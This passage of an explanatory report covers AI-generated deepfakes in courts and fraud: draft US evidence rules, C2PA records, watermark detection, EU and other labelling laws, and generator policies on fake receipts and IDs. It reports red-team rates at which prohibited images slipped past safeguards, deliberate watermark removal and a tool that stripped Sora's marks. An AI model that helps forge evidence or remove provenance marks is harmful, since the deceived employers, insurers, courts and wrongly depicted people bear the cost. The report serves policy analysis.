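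Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee, suggested that a sworn denial might be enough to pass the first step. Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts its proposals, replied that the judge would still have to find the denial sufficient. If judges routinely accepted such denials, anyone willing to lie under oath could trigger the higher standard. The neighbour's denial could also be true if the clip were real but showed somebody who looks like him, so it is weak evidence that AI made the clip.

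To counter the log, the homeowner might produce the original file, a witness who heard the glass break, or proof that the company's server was down. If she has only a copy on her phone and no witness, a judge might exclude the clip even though it is genuine.

The draft rule covers only generative AI. Delfino (2025), a law professor who wrote her own version of the rule, persuaded the committee that the broader term "artificial intelligence" could cover harmless tools, such as software that sharpens security footage. But a person challenging evidence may not know how a fake was made, as with the doorbell photographs in *Mendones*.

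### Draft Rule 707 and machine analysis

Another draft, Rule 707, covers evidence that the proponent openly presents as the product of AI. If the homeowner's camera app used facial recognition to name the visitor, and she offered that result as proof of identity without an expert, she would have to show that the software used sufficient data and reliable methods, as is required of an expert witness. Rule 901 would still govern the clip itself. Rule 707 would probably also apply to a deepfake detector's score if a party showed it to a jury without an expert.

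The committee published a version for comment in August 2025. Of the 59 written comments it received by the deadline, 3 supported the rule without reservation, 27 called for changes and 27 opposed it. Many commenters said the term "machine-generated" was too broad.

The current draft refers to artificial intelligence instead and normally requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) had said that if a system's workings can't be explained, a party could make up for this by showing how developers trained it and proving that its error rate is low. The revised explanatory note adds that the party should use an expert to show how the system was trained.

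### Why the committee is waiting

Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary Panel Debates AI, Deepfakes as Shutdown Continues* reports that several judges at the panel's November 2025 meeting wanted to know how common deepfake disputes were before they proposed a rule. The Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research arm, surveyed federal trial judges in January 2026. Of those surveyed, 931 judges (45%) responded, and only 15 said that a litigant in one of their cases had challenged an exhibit as a deepfake.

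Of those 15 judges, 5 wanted to amend the rules and 10 did not. Of the judges who had never seen such a challenge and who answered the question, 55% wanted an amendment. Judges may find these disputes easier to handle than they expect, but 15 judges are too few to establish that.

The survey also counted challenges to evidence rather than fakes. One respondent described an informant who gave the government false audiovisual evidence that led to an innocent person's indictment. The informant later pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice. The record in the innocent person's case contained no ruling on the evidence, and the details emerged only at the informant's sentencing.

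The committee debated the draft on 7 May 2026. Furman argued that deepfakes differ from older forgeries because they are easy to make, hard to detect and especially powerful when jurors see or hear them. The federal public defender wanted to publish the draft for comment. Capra argued that judges would gain experience with deepfakes, unlike jurors, who usually see only one case.

Elizabeth Shapiro of the Justice Department said the existing rules were adequate and that a special rule might encourage more deepfake claims and delay trials. She also asked how anyone could pass the first step if fakes were undetectable. Capra acknowledged the problem but said a file's origin on a particular device, or its place among other genuine files, might reveal a forgery. Other members pointed out that courts have long dealt with forged signatures and that knowingly offering a deepfake is a crime.

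In an essay discussed in the committee's papers, the law professor Ed Cheng argues that no new rule is needed because, as fakes become common, jurors will trust video less and rely more on the witness who presents it. Capra replied that fakes would fool many jurors before that happened. A general loss of trust would also weaken real recordings as evidence, so Cheng's solution does little for someone like the woman in *Amyda*.

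In May, the committee decided not to publish either draft. It kept Rule 901(c) in reserve and planned a conference with technical experts and trial lawyers for the autumn. Even if it had published the draft that summer, the rule could not have taken effect before 1 December 2028. Furman accepted that waiting would add another year.

PolicyRisk's *Appellate Rules Committee Sets October Hybrid Meeting Date* lists the committee's next meeting for 15 October in Boston. In *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, Lawyers for Civil Justice asked participants to consider whether the rules were necessary and whether companies could work with them. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Meta had warned about deepfakes in US courts, although few cases had come to light. Law360's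 *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI project. The committee that oversees the evidence panel meets on 5 January 2027.

### Who pays to prove a recording real

The cost of checking digital evidence is already a problem under the existing rules, according to UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)*. Under draft Rule 901(c), a tenant with a genuine video would not have to hire an expert just because a landlord called it fake. But if the landlord paid for a forensic report, the tenant would have to meet a higher standard and might need an expert too. A tenant facing a fabricated video may not be able to afford the evidence needed to start an inquiry.

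The survey suggests that many judges would not insist on an expert at the first step. Of the 679 who described what they would require, 42% mentioned some minimal evidence, such as an affidavit, 35% a reasoned argument, and only 3% expert evidence. The draft rule requires evidence, so a litigant with only an argument might do worse under it than before some judges today.

Urgent hearings leave less time to check whether a recording is authentic. Schlegel, the Louisiana appeals judge, has warned that someone could clone his voice, make a threatening recording and use it to obtain a restraining order against him. A stricter test for authenticity would help a person falsely accused with such a recording, but it could delay protection for someone with a genuine recording of a threat.

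### Guidance for judges and lawyers

Judges can already use a short guide from the National Center for State Courts and the Thomson Reuters Institute. It suggests asking where an exhibit came from, who had access to it, whether anyone altered it and what other evidence supports it. A litigant can often answer these questions without an expert.

In October 2026 the Canadian Judicial Council released guidance to help federally appointed judges deal with AI tools and deepfakes (Mach, 2026, *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines*). Lee explains that the guidance is not binding and creates no new law. Under the guidance, judges should decide a deepfake claim on the rest of the evidence, rather than accept it merely because the technology exists or brush it aside. The Council also recommends familiar tools such as cross-examination and records of who handled a file.

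Louisiana's Act 250 of 2025 requires lawyers to use reasonable diligence to verify the authenticity of evidence before offering it. This might stop some fakes before they reach a judge, but it would not have helped in *Mendones*, where the plaintiffs had no lawyer.

### Deepfake claims in front of a jury

A defendant who fails to keep a video out of evidence can still try to make the jury doubt it. The defendant in *Amyda* told the jury, without any evidence, that the video was fake. In *United States v. Martinez*, a federal judge in California refused a defendant's request to inspect wiretap equipment but allowed him to argue to the jury that the recordings were fabricated. Capra criticised this result because jurors can still hear an unsupported accusation.

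Judges can limit such arguments under existing law. The note to draft Rule 901(c) cites a case in which one side wanted to demonstrate how easily people can fake text messages. An appeals court upheld the exclusion of the demonstration because nothing connected it to the messages in the case. A federal court in New York overturned a verdict after a defence lawyer told the jury, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured".

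The liar's dividend may be smaller for video than for written reports. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025) reports five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Dismissing a real scandal as misinformation helped politicians keep support when participants had read about the scandal, but it was largely ineffective when they had seen video of it. The participants were judging politicians, not deciding a trial, and they answered before the release of Sora 2. Jurors who have since seen many realistic fakes may be more willing to doubt a genuine video.

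## Content Credentials, watermarks and labelling laws

Neither side in *Amyda* could trace the video's history. Content Credentials (the signed records of the C2PA standard) and invisible watermarks are both meant to keep some of a file's history in the file itself. Governments have started to require such marks, and European Union rules have required developers of AI generators to add them since 2 August 2026.

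### How a signed record works

Suppose a driver photographs a dented door with a phone that supports C2PA and sends the picture to her insurer. The phone creates the record and the insurer's software checks it:

1. The phone writes a list of *assertions*, which are statements about the file. They may give the time and the model of the phone, and state that the picture came from its camera.
2. It calculates a *hash*, a short code that comes out differently if anyone alters even one pixel. The hash binds the record to this picture.
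3. It signs the assertions and the hash with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, but only the holder of the secret key can produce it.
4. It adds a certificate, in which a recognised authority vouches that the key belongs to this manufacturer's product.
5. The insurer's software recalculates the hash, checks the signature and confirms that the certificate comes from an authority it trusts.

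If the driver edits the picture in a program that supports the standard, the program adds a second record that describes the edit and refers to the first. A generator makes its record in the same way as the phone but marks the picture as produced by an AI model.

A valid record shows that the product named in the certificate signed these statements and that nobody has changed the file since. The insurer still has to trust the signer that the statements are true. Even true statements do not show when the damage happened, because the phone would sign a photograph of a two-year-old dent in the same way as a photograph of a dent from this morning. If the check fails, the file has changed since it was signed. Someone may have painted in a scratch, or a messaging app may only have compressed the picture.

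A missing record shows very little, because many cameras and phones never add one and files that had one often lose it. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, downloads, resizing, changes of file format and screenshots among the causes. The record is stored in the image file, and a screenshot creates a new file containing only what was on the screen. A platform that compresses an upload also creates a new file and often doesn't copy the record into it. Copying it would not be enough, because the compressed picture would no longer match the hash in the record. The platform would have to sign a new record that refers to the old one.

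### Testing for an invisible watermark

A watermark can survive a screenshot because it is part of the picture. Its detector checks whether the picture matches a secret pattern more closely than it would by chance.

In an invented example, a generator makes tiny changes across each image to encode 64 bits, each of which is a 0 or a 1. The detector reads 64 values from a picture and compares them with the correct ones. In an unmarked picture, each value has an even chance of matching, so about 32 should match. The standard deviation, the typical spread around that average, is √(64 × ½ × ½) = 4. If 50 match, the result is (50 − 32) ÷ 4 = 4.5 standard deviations above the average. An unmarked picture would match at least 50 bits about 3.5 times in a million.

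The developer decides how many matches to require. With a cut-off of 50, the detector would wrongly flag about 3,500 of every billion unmarked pictures. But compression and cropping damage some of the bits in marked pictures. If only 40 still match, a detector with that cut-off won't report a watermark. Forty matches is 2 standard deviations above the average for unmarked pictures, and about 3% of them would reach it. The calculation also assumes that readings from unmarked pictures behave like coin tosses, which the developer has to test on many kinds of image. A mostly blank page may offer fewer places to hide the signal than a street scene.

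The detectors in the SLED-1400 and TextFake experiments had to judge whether an image was AI-generated from its general characteristics. A watermark detector looks for one known signal, so it can have far fewer false alarms, but it cannot recognise images from generators that do not add that signal.

SynthID is Google DeepMind's invisible watermark, which Google adds to images made with its own tools. In May 2026 OpenAI adopted it for images made through ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its developer interface. OpenAI also kept the C2PA records it had attached to its images since 2024, because a record can carry details such as the tool and the date, while a watermark is more likely to survive copying. It extended SynthID to audio in July 2026 and announced in October that it was expanding the work to text in the EU.

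Anyone can upload a file to OpenAI's checker, which looks for both marks. If it finds neither, the result is inconclusive. OpenAI says the file may predate the marks, come from an unsupported product, or have been changed in ways that degraded the signal.

A positive result also needs careful interpretation. OpenAI describes it as a sign that its tools "processed" the file, so an employee who asked ChatGPT to sharpen a blurred photograph of a genuine receipt might get the same result as one who asked it to generate a fake restaurant bill. The check does not identify who made the file or why.

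### Deliberate removal

Watermarks survive accidental damage better than deliberate removal. In 2025, Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner, computer scientists at the University of Waterloo, tested several image watermarks against a deliberate attack. Afterwards, even the best-performing scheme was detectable in only 43% of images. An employee faking a $32 lunch receipt is unlikely to have the skill or patience for such an attack, but a professional forger may.

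Anyone who runs an open-weight model controls the whole process and can leave the watermark out. Genuine images can also end up with watermarks. Researchers have copied some watermarks onto them, and a light edit in a commercial tool can legitimately add one to a real photograph. Someone who dislikes what the photograph shows can then cite the watermark as proof that AI generated it.

### The senator in the hospital bed

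In July 2026, an AI-generated picture of the American senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed spread on Reddit and X. He had been out of public view for weeks after going into hospital. eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026) reports that the fact-checking site Snopes found Google's SynthID watermark in the picture after people had copied it many times. The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* says the watermark had survived screenshots on both platforms, which would normally have destroyed a C2PA record.

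On 12 July McConnell's office released a photograph of him with his wife in a rehabilitation facility. Some X users called it AI-generated or said it dated from a 2023 hospital stay. In *Social media users spread conspiracy theories about Mitch McConnell after photo release*, McCullough (2026) found no earlier copy online, and several forensic experts told McCullough they saw no evidence of AI generation.

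A watermark in the hospital picture was strong evidence that AI had made or edited it, but the same test could not have settled the second dispute. Finding no watermark in the rehabilitation photograph would not have shown that it was real, because some generators add no mark. The experts had to examine the photograph itself, which takes longer and leads only to the weaker conclusion that they had found nothing wrong.

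Fact-checkers have also used SynthID on less prominent pictures, such as an image that circulated in June 2026 and supposedly showed a Californian stuffing a ballot box. PolitiFact (2026) uploaded it to Google's Gemini chatbot, and the result indicated that Google AI had generated or edited it. People had shared the picture as real even though the Gemini logo was visible in the corner.

### Signed capture

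A camera signature could have helped with the rehabilitation photograph if the senator's office had published the original file. With signed capture, the camera marks the genuine image, so the method does not depend on forgers using generators that mark their output.

Google's Pixel 10 phones, released in 2025, attach Content Credentials to every photograph taken with the standard camera app. At the start of 2026, the doorbell camera maker Ring introduced Ring Verify, a public tool that confirms a clip has not changed since it was downloaded from Ring's servers. A clip fails the check if it has been trimmed or its brightness adjusted, so a homeowner who shortens footage of a burglary should also keep the full download. The tool cannot verify clips from customers who have switched on end-to-end encryption, which prevents Ring from seeing the footage.

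Content Credentials matter less for police body-camera footage, because the force already holds the original. An evidence system can calculate a hash when an officer uploads a recording and log everyone who opens it afterwards. If a defendant later claims that someone inserted words, as the man in the Nevada casino case did, an analyst can compare the exhibit's hash with the stored one. A match shows that the recording has not changed since the upload. Earlier changes could go undetected unless the camera signed the footage as it recorded.

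Signing also relies on the camera maker's security. In September 2025 Nikon revoked the certificates for its Z6III camera after a photographer showed that it could sign an image that did not come from a genuine capture. Revocation protects people who check images later, but it also means that honest owners' signatures no longer pass the check. Even when signing is secure, the camera may have photographed a staged scene or a printed picture.

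If insurers or courts come to expect a signature, people whose older phones can't add one will look suspicious. A photographer documenting abuse may also have good reason not to attach the time and device model to every file.

### From the generator to the person deciding

The three formats from the earlier cases are sent by different routes, and how well the marks survive depends on the route. The table assumes a hosted generator that adds both a C2PA record and an invisible watermark.

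| Item | On the way | What probably remains | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receipt image | Screenshot, then an upload to the expense system | The watermark, if the system does not shrink the image too far | The employer's software, if it queries the generator's checker |
| Photo of a real car with an added dent | Messaging app or claims portal | The watermark, perhaps weakened if AI changed only a small area | The insurer's software |
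| Security-style clip | Social media upload, download and repeated reposting | Possibly the watermark, rarely the record | The platform, or a fact-checker after the clip has spread |

In all three cases, the person deciding normally sees only the picture. An approver looking at a receipt in an expense system has no reason to notice a watermark unless the software checks for one and displays the result. OpenAI now offers access to its checker so that companies can build it into their upload forms. The check covers only OpenAI's own marks, and an employee can just as easily use another company's generator.

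Suppose an employer has 1,000 receipts, 20 of them fake, and checks them for watermarks from all the main hosted generators. If half of the fakes still carry a readable mark, the check finds 10. It flags almost no genuine receipts, apart from any that an employee sharpened with an AI tool. A much larger share of its flags is therefore correct than when lay people or language models judged receipts in the experiments. But 10 fakes remain among the other 990 receipts, so the employer would be wrong to treat those 990 as verified.

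Image watermarks do not cover documents that a chatbot writes as code. A web page or PDF can consist of text and layout instructions, which the user's software turns into something that looks like an invoice. No image generator is involved, so the document has no image watermark. The same was true of documents made with the old template websites. OpenAI's checker accepts PDFs, images and audio, but the company's help page lists marks only for images and audio.

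Text watermarks are unlikely to fill this gap. They usually work by slightly favouring certain words, which requires a passage long enough for a pattern to emerge. A receipt has few words, and the model can't vary the merchant's name or the prices.

### Whether platforms keep and show the marks

Social media platforms decide whether viewers learn about a clip's marks. Two tests in autumn 2025 suggest that viewers usually did not. Indicator, a publication about online deception, published AI-made images and videos on several large platforms and checked 516 posts, of which the platforms had correctly labelled about 30%. The Washington Post uploaded a Sora video with Content Credentials to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the clip was not real, in a description they had to open.

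Both tests used material that was easy to identify because the testers had left the generators' marks in place. The results are therefore better evidence of the platforms' willingness to read and display marks than of how well detection works in difficult cases. They also predate most of the legal duties described below, so current rates may be higher. Neither test measured how often an invisible watermark was still readable in the published copy.

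A label that appears on only 30% of AI posts can mislead viewers about the rest. Someone who has learned to expect labels may assume an AI-generated clip of a supermarket arrest is real because the platform failed to label it.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the EU AI Act sets different duties for providers and deployers. Providers, the companies that offer AI systems under their own name, must mark the output in a machine-readable way and make it detectable as AI-generated. Deployers, who use AI systems professionally, must visibly label deep fakes. A deployer cannot rely on the provider's hidden mark, because viewers would need special software to see it.

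The duties have applied since 2 August 2026. An amending law, in force since 27 July according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL, gave providers of generators already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add the marks. That period has just ended, and nobody has to add marks to images made before August. An unmarked file may therefore still be legal.

For a claims handler, the most useful part of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) is the distinction between minor and substantial edits. Brightening, sharpening and removing noise need no mark, but inserting or replacing an object does if it changes the meaning of the picture. Extreme lightening or darkening also needs a mark if it changes what the picture conveys. A customer's photo therefore needs a mark if a dent has been added, but not if an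 existing dent has only been brightened slightly. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

The guidelines exclude source code from the marking duty, including markup languages, which describe how a page should look. They also exclude short sequences of numbers or letters. A provider might therefore comply with the rule even if its chatbot writes a false invoice as code and leaves it unmarked, although the Commission does not discuss this case.

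A company that offers an image generator must mark the output even if it releases the software as open source. But the duty applies to complete systems, and the European Commission only encourages developers who publish a model on its own to build marking into it. Someone who downloads such a model and runs it at home may be using a generator whose output no provider had to mark.

Platforms that only pass on other people's content have no duty under Article 50. The Commission strongly encourages them to preserve the marks, and large platforms have separate duties to deal with systemic risks such as disinformation. Fines for providers and deployers can reach up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two amounts is the maximum.

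### The EU Code of Practice

Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in June 2026. The law firm Freshfields' summary, *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), explains that the Code normally requires at least two layers of marking because no single technique is good enough. For pictures and video, these are signed metadata and an invisible watermark. The Code does not name C2PA, but IPTC (2026), which sets technical standards for news media, observes that it is the only existing technology that fits the Code's description of the metadata.

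Free-form text cannot carry metadata, so one layer of marking is enough. The Code requires a watermark only in text longer than 200 tokens (the chunks of text that language models process, often shorter than a word). Many receipts would be shorter than that.

Signatories must also make detection available to the public, in principle for free. Small providers may charge heavy users if the service is expensive to run, but fact-checkers, researchers and the police always have free access. The summary does not list insurers or employers in that group, so a company that checks every claim might have to pay some providers.

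IPTC says a fact-checker currently has to upload a picture to each provider's checker in turn. The Code requires providers to make their watermark detection work together by 2 February 2027. One option is a public signpost in the file showing which detector to use, and another is a shared detector. Either could let an expense system make one query instead of a dozen.

Signatories also promise not to remove existing marks when a user uploads a marked picture, as far as technically feasible. Their terms must forbid users from removing the marks. The promise matters for edited evidence because a forger may pass a picture through several tools. However, it binds only the companies that signed.

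On 18 November 2026 the European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories, of which 103 had signed the section for providers. They include Google, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Black Forest Labs, the developer of the Flux image models. The list does not include xAI, Alibaba, ByteDance or Tencent, which make several of the generators discussed earlier. These four companies must still obey the Act if they offer those systems in the EU, but must show by other means that their marks are adequate.

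The Code supplies three icons for visible labels, but deployers may use something equivalent instead. In user tests in several EU countries, people noticed and understood the icons better when they came with a word such as "modified".

### Is a fake receipt a deep fake?

Under the Act, a deep fake is a picture, sound recording or video made or altered with AI that resembles existing people, animals, things, places or events and falsely appears authentic or truthful. An AI-generated picture of a till receipt probably meets this definition, although none of the examples in the Commission's guidelines is a receipt or an official document.

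The European Commission interprets "existing" to include anything that could plausibly exist, so the word covers a receipt for an invented lunch. A paper slip counts as an object, and the picture would appear authentic to someone approving expenses. The forger's intention makes no difference, since the test is how the content would appear to the people likely to see it.

An AI-made replacement for a lost receipt would probably qualify too, even if its total is correct. Under the guidelines, content is authentic if it is what it purports to be and truthful if its facts are right. The replacement is truthful but not authentic, and the definition covers content that fails either test.

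Which labelling rule applies can depend on the format. A photograph-like image of an invoice is image content, while a plain text document with the same merchant and total is text. The separate rule for AI-written text applies only to text published to inform the public on matters of public interest.

Even if the receipt is a deep fake, the person who made it may have no duty to label it, because the Act exempts people who use AI for a purely personal, non-professional activity. A shopper who fakes one picture of mouldy fruit would probably be exempt. So would someone who posts an invented police clip for fun, since the guidelines give deep fakes shared on social media in a personal capacity as an example. A person who regularly earns money from an activity counts as acting professionally. That might include someone whose account is funded by advertising on posts of fake immigration raids,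 and perhaps even the employee of the optical retailer who filed 45 generated receipts.

In the last case, the law would require the employee to label each false receipt as AI-generated. Nobody planning to deceive an employer would comply, and ordinary fraud law already covers the deception. The provider's hidden mark is more useful because it can reach the employer without the employee's cooperation. Visible labels mainly help with people who are willing to be honest, such as film-makers and advertisers.

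### China, California and India

Other jurisdictions put more of the burden on platforms. The table compares their main duties with those in the EU.

| Rules | Developers of generators | Platforms |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50, from 2 August 2026 | Add machine-readable marks and make detection available | No duty under this article |
| China's labelling measures, from 1 September 2025 | Add visible labels and hidden metadata | Check uploads and label them as AI-generated, possibly so or suspected |
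| California's AI Transparency Act, from 2 August 2026 | If they have over a million monthly users, add hidden marks, offer a visible one and provide a free checker | From 2027, large platforms must show provenance data and not knowingly strip it |
| India's amended IT rules, from 20 February 2026 | Add labels and, where feasible, permanent metadata | Large platforms must ask uploaders whether content is synthetic and verify the answers |

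Platforms in China label AI-generated content in one of three ways, depending on the evidence that it is AI-generated. They use the firmest wording when they find the generator's metadata, weaker wording when only the uploader has declared the content, and "suspected" when they have only detected traces of AI. Viewers can therefore see how much the platform knows, although an honest photographer may find it hard to get a wrong "suspected" label removed. Developers may supply content without the visible label if a user asks, provided they explain the user's duties and keep a record for at least six months.

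California will also require camera and phone makers to offer signed capture as an option in devices produced from 2028. India's rules go furthest on forged papers because they require services that make synthetic content to prevent its use for false documents and false electronic records, not only to label it.

These platform duties cover social networks and similar services. They hardly apply to the private channels where most false claims arrive, such as an employer's expense system or an insurer's claims portal. China's measures had been in force for more than two months when the buyer of the eight crabs sent the AI-made video, but the seller still had to notice the fake.

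### The labelled bridge collapse

Viewers can also see an AI label and still believe the false claim. Wu and colleagues describe a video of a bridge collapse in Chongqing that carried a correct AI label, but the authorities still detained the person who published it. Viewers who read the label learned that no camera had filmed the scene, but they could still believe that a bridge had fallen, since news programmes often use animation to reconstruct real accidents.

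European law also treats labelling and legality as separate issues. The European Commission says that labelling a deep fake does not make it lawful, and that a platform should decide whether content is illegal without regard to the label. The Arizona court in *Horcasitas* likewise found that disclosing the use of AI did not correct a false impression about whose words the judge was hearing.

However, publishers have less reason to label a video if they expect the same penalty either way, and an unlabelled fake does more damage. Detention is also severe, and could deter satire or a safety campaign about old bridges. An authority can treat an honest label as evidence that the publisher did not mean to deceive, and then look at what the caption claimed. Viewers in Chongqing could not tell from the AI label that no bridge had collapsed, but a line stating this would have made it clear.

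## How a generator should answer requests for evidence-like content

An AI label does not make a false claim true, so developers also have to decide which requests their generators should fulfil. Their written rules mostly concern how people use images. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation" and the use of a person's likeness without consent in ways that could confuse viewers about what is authentic. They do not mention receipts, identity cards, official notices or camera footage, so a picture of a till receipt breaks the rules only if someone intends to deceive with it.

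Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) takes the same approach. It bans fraud and deceptive impersonation, but Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes. Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* list outputs that the app should avoid, including erroneous disaster alerts, but do not name any type of document.

The most explicit rule is in the *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) of SpaceXSI, formerly xAI, which prohibits "falsifying, forging, fabricating, or materially misrepresenting" evidence, documents, records, identities, credentials and signatures. The policy also forbids removing provenance marks and running a website that sells prohibited outputs, which would cover a business like OnlyFake's. Read literally, the ban on fabricating documents could include a practice receipt for a fictional café, although the clause appears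 in a list of harmful and abusive activities.

Chatbots that write documents as code raise the same question. An archived version of Anthropic's usage policy bars users from impersonating real entities, which presumably covers a false invoice in a real company's name. OpenAI's commerce policies do name fake IDs and services that make false documents, but those rules concern what merchants may sell.

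When fake receipts spread in spring 2025, OpenAI spokesperson Taya Christianson defended allowing them. She told TechCrunch, according to TechRadar, that they could help with "teaching people about financial literacy". A teacher might reasonably use an invented receipt to explain sales tax, but the lesson does not need a real restaurant's logo. Axios found that ChatGPT would readily add a real coffee chain's logo to a fake receipt.

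### What happened when people asked

In the same 2025 test, ChatGPT refused to make a replica of a New Jersey driving licence. It offered a generic card with a fictional name instead, and the reporter found the result unconvincing.

A year later, a writer for The Atlantic tried ChatGPT Images 2.0 about a week after its release. *Deepfakes Are Coming for Your Bank Account* (2026) describes more than 100 fraudulent images the writer made with little effort, including prescriptions, bank alerts and passports. One was a driving licence, made by editing a sample from the website of Washington, D.C.'s licensing office. Axios had used a text description to request a card, so we cannot tell whether OpenAI had relaxed its checks or edits passed more easily than descriptions. Google's tools also produced fake materials. Neither journalist counted refusals, but the audit of 16 generators described earlier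 found a 92% success rate for identity documents.

OpenAI publishes the results of tests in which it tries to make its models produce prohibited images. The Images 2.5 system card reports that such an image would have reached the user after 1.09% of these prompts for one model and 1.41% for the other. Both figures are low partly because more than three quarters of the prompts led to a harmless picture.

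The category closest to forgery is "Nonviolent & Violent Wrongdoing". With the first model, the safeguards blocked 10.2% of those prompts and let a prohibited image through on another 2.86%. Excluding harmless images, the safeguards therefore failed about 22% of the time, compared with less than 1% for sexual content. OpenAI gives no separate figure for false documents, and its graders may not have counted an ordinary lunch receipt as prohibited.

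### Allowing the image and punishing misuse

One position is that a generator should make a receipt when asked and leave punishment to the developer and the courts. A picture of a receipt causes no loss until someone files it as an expense, and fraud law already covers the filing. An employer can also compare the claim with a card record, which the developer never sees. Refusing everyone would burden teachers and designers because a few other people commit fraud.

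Developers act against some misuse. Insurance Journal's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026) reports that OpenAI found a cluster of accounts running a dating scam that probably defrauded hundreds of Indonesian men a month. Google uses automated systems and human review to enforce its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, according to the policy's enforcement page. Wu and colleagues report that xAI introduced an identifier to help trace abuse by people who use its models through the developer interface.

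A fake $32 receipt is harder to trace than a scam with hundreds of victims because it may involve only one ordinary-looking request. The employer would have to notice the fake and report it before the developer could connect it to an account. Losing an account also matters little to some offenders. Lee (2025) reports in *North Korean hackers used ChatGPT to help forge deepfake ID* that suspected North Korean hackers used ChatGPT to help forge a military ID, and such a group can open another account. A person falsely shown committing a crime may also lose a job long before anyone punishes the user who made the fake.

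### Refusing a format, as copiers do with banknotes

A developer could instead have the generator refuse every request for certain formats, whatever the user's reason. All users would then get the same answer, and the generator would not need to detect which of them are lying.

Banknotes are the best-known precedent. Many notes carry a pattern of small rings, and colour copiers that detect it do not reproduce the note. Since 2003, Adobe Photoshop has included detection software from a group of central banks and has blocked images that the software identifies as currency. Both systems block copying regardless of why the user wants a copy.

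This works because each currency has one issuing authority and a small number of designs. The authority can add a machine-readable pattern and give manufacturers the means to detect it. Few people have an honest need for an exact copy, and those who do can often use a specimen image from the central bank. An ordinary holiday photograph is unlikely to set off the detector.

Receipts have no single design because millions of merchants issue them, and the layout can change whenever a shop replaces its till. No authority could add a common pattern for a filter to detect, so the filter would have to recognise receipts in general, including those in a maths worksheet or an advertisement for accounting software. A forger does not need to copy an existing receipt, since someone approving an expense claim who has never visited the restaurant will accept any plausible layout.

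Identity cards are closer to banknotes because each issuer has only a few current designs and often publishes samples. A developer could therefore train a filter to recognise the Washington sample that the Atlantic writer edited. Official notices vary more, though a filter might recognise a tax authority's letterhead. Security footage has no standard design for a filter to recognise, and a ban on all imitations of it would also block those made for films, safety training and the joke about Sam Altman and the graphics cards.

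Banknote detection has never covered all software, and shopkeepers still check the paper. A bank that accepts a photograph of an identity card does not examine the card itself, so it would depend more heavily on the generator's filter.

### Judging by context

A model that screens requests by how the image is likely to be used can give a designer an invoice template and refuse a fraudster. This allows more honest uses than a ban on invoices, and it can prevent some harm.

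However, users can lie about their purpose, and a rule that relies on their explanations favors those who give none. A generator may refuse an employee who says that she has lost a receipt, but give the picture to a colleague who simply asks for a restaurant receipt. A developer can reduce this problem by giving more weight to what the finished image would show. A real restaurant's name beside a particular date and total is visible in the request, whatever reason the user gives.

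Judgement also works better if the model can ask a question or suggest an alternative. *UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a safety test of models that handle both text and images, found that all of GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5's refusals of image requests came from the surrounding system, which returned an error or no output. Neither model wrote an explanation. An honest user who receives only an error does not learn that a fictional version would have been acceptable.

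### Allowing the image if it carries a mark

A generator could also produce nearly anything as long as it marks the result. The word "SPECIMEN" printed across a card warns recipients without requiring any software, and it barely inconveniences a design student. Marks were central to OpenAI's defence of Sora in December 2025. In its reply, published by the Business & Human Rights Centre, the company cited its visible watermarks, C2PA metadata and action against violations.

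A visible mark works only until someone removes it, and a free tool removed Sora's in about four minutes. Hidden marks are less obtrusive, but most people who approve expenses have no software to detect them. Some honest users also need an unmarked image. A film, for example, cannot have "AI-GENERATED" across a shot that is supposed to come from a shop's camera. A mark also does little to protect a woman whom a fake clip shows stealing from her employer. Neighbours may remember the scene and forget the label, and the clip can humiliate her even if they all know it is fake.

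### Five requests

The four positions often lead to the same answer once the request is specific. The table applies four questions to five requests and shows how a careful model might answer each request.

| Request | Real issuer or person? | Specific false event? | Likely recipient | Would a marked or fictional version serve? | Careful answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training receipt for an invented café | No | No | Trainees | Yes | Make it, with a visible "training example" line |
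| Replacement for a lost restaurant receipt | Yes, the restaurant | Not if the meal took place | The employer | A signed statement would | Decline the imitation and draft the statement |
| Robbery clip for a film | No, if the shop and people are invented | No, it is fiction | The film's audience | Fictional yes, visibly marked no | Make it, with hidden marks |
| Clip of a named neighbour stealing | Yes | Yes | Police, other neighbours or social media | No | Refuse |
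| Specimen identity card | Only if it copies a real design | No | Students, designers or staff who check cards | Usually | Make a marked card for an invented country |

The training receipt is the easiest to allow, and it is close to OpenAI's example of financial literacy. People could still disagree about the visible line. It offers some protection, because an expense system that never checks whether a merchant exists would accept a receipt from an invented café. A trainer who teaches staff to spot fakes may object that the line gives away the answer. She could put the warning on the slide around the picture instead, but then anyone could copy the receipt without it.

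When an employee asks for a picture of a receipt she has lost, the model cannot find out whether the meal took place. Even if it did, the picture would falsely suggest that the restaurant's till had printed the receipt. The model can offer to write a missing-receipt statement with the date, amount and reason for the meal, and suggest asking the restaurant for a copy. The statement gives an honest employee most of what she needs, though some people would say that a developer should not obstruct someone recovering her own money. Others would allow a replacement headed "reconstructed by the employee", because the employer would then know what it was, but many employers ban reconstructed receipts.

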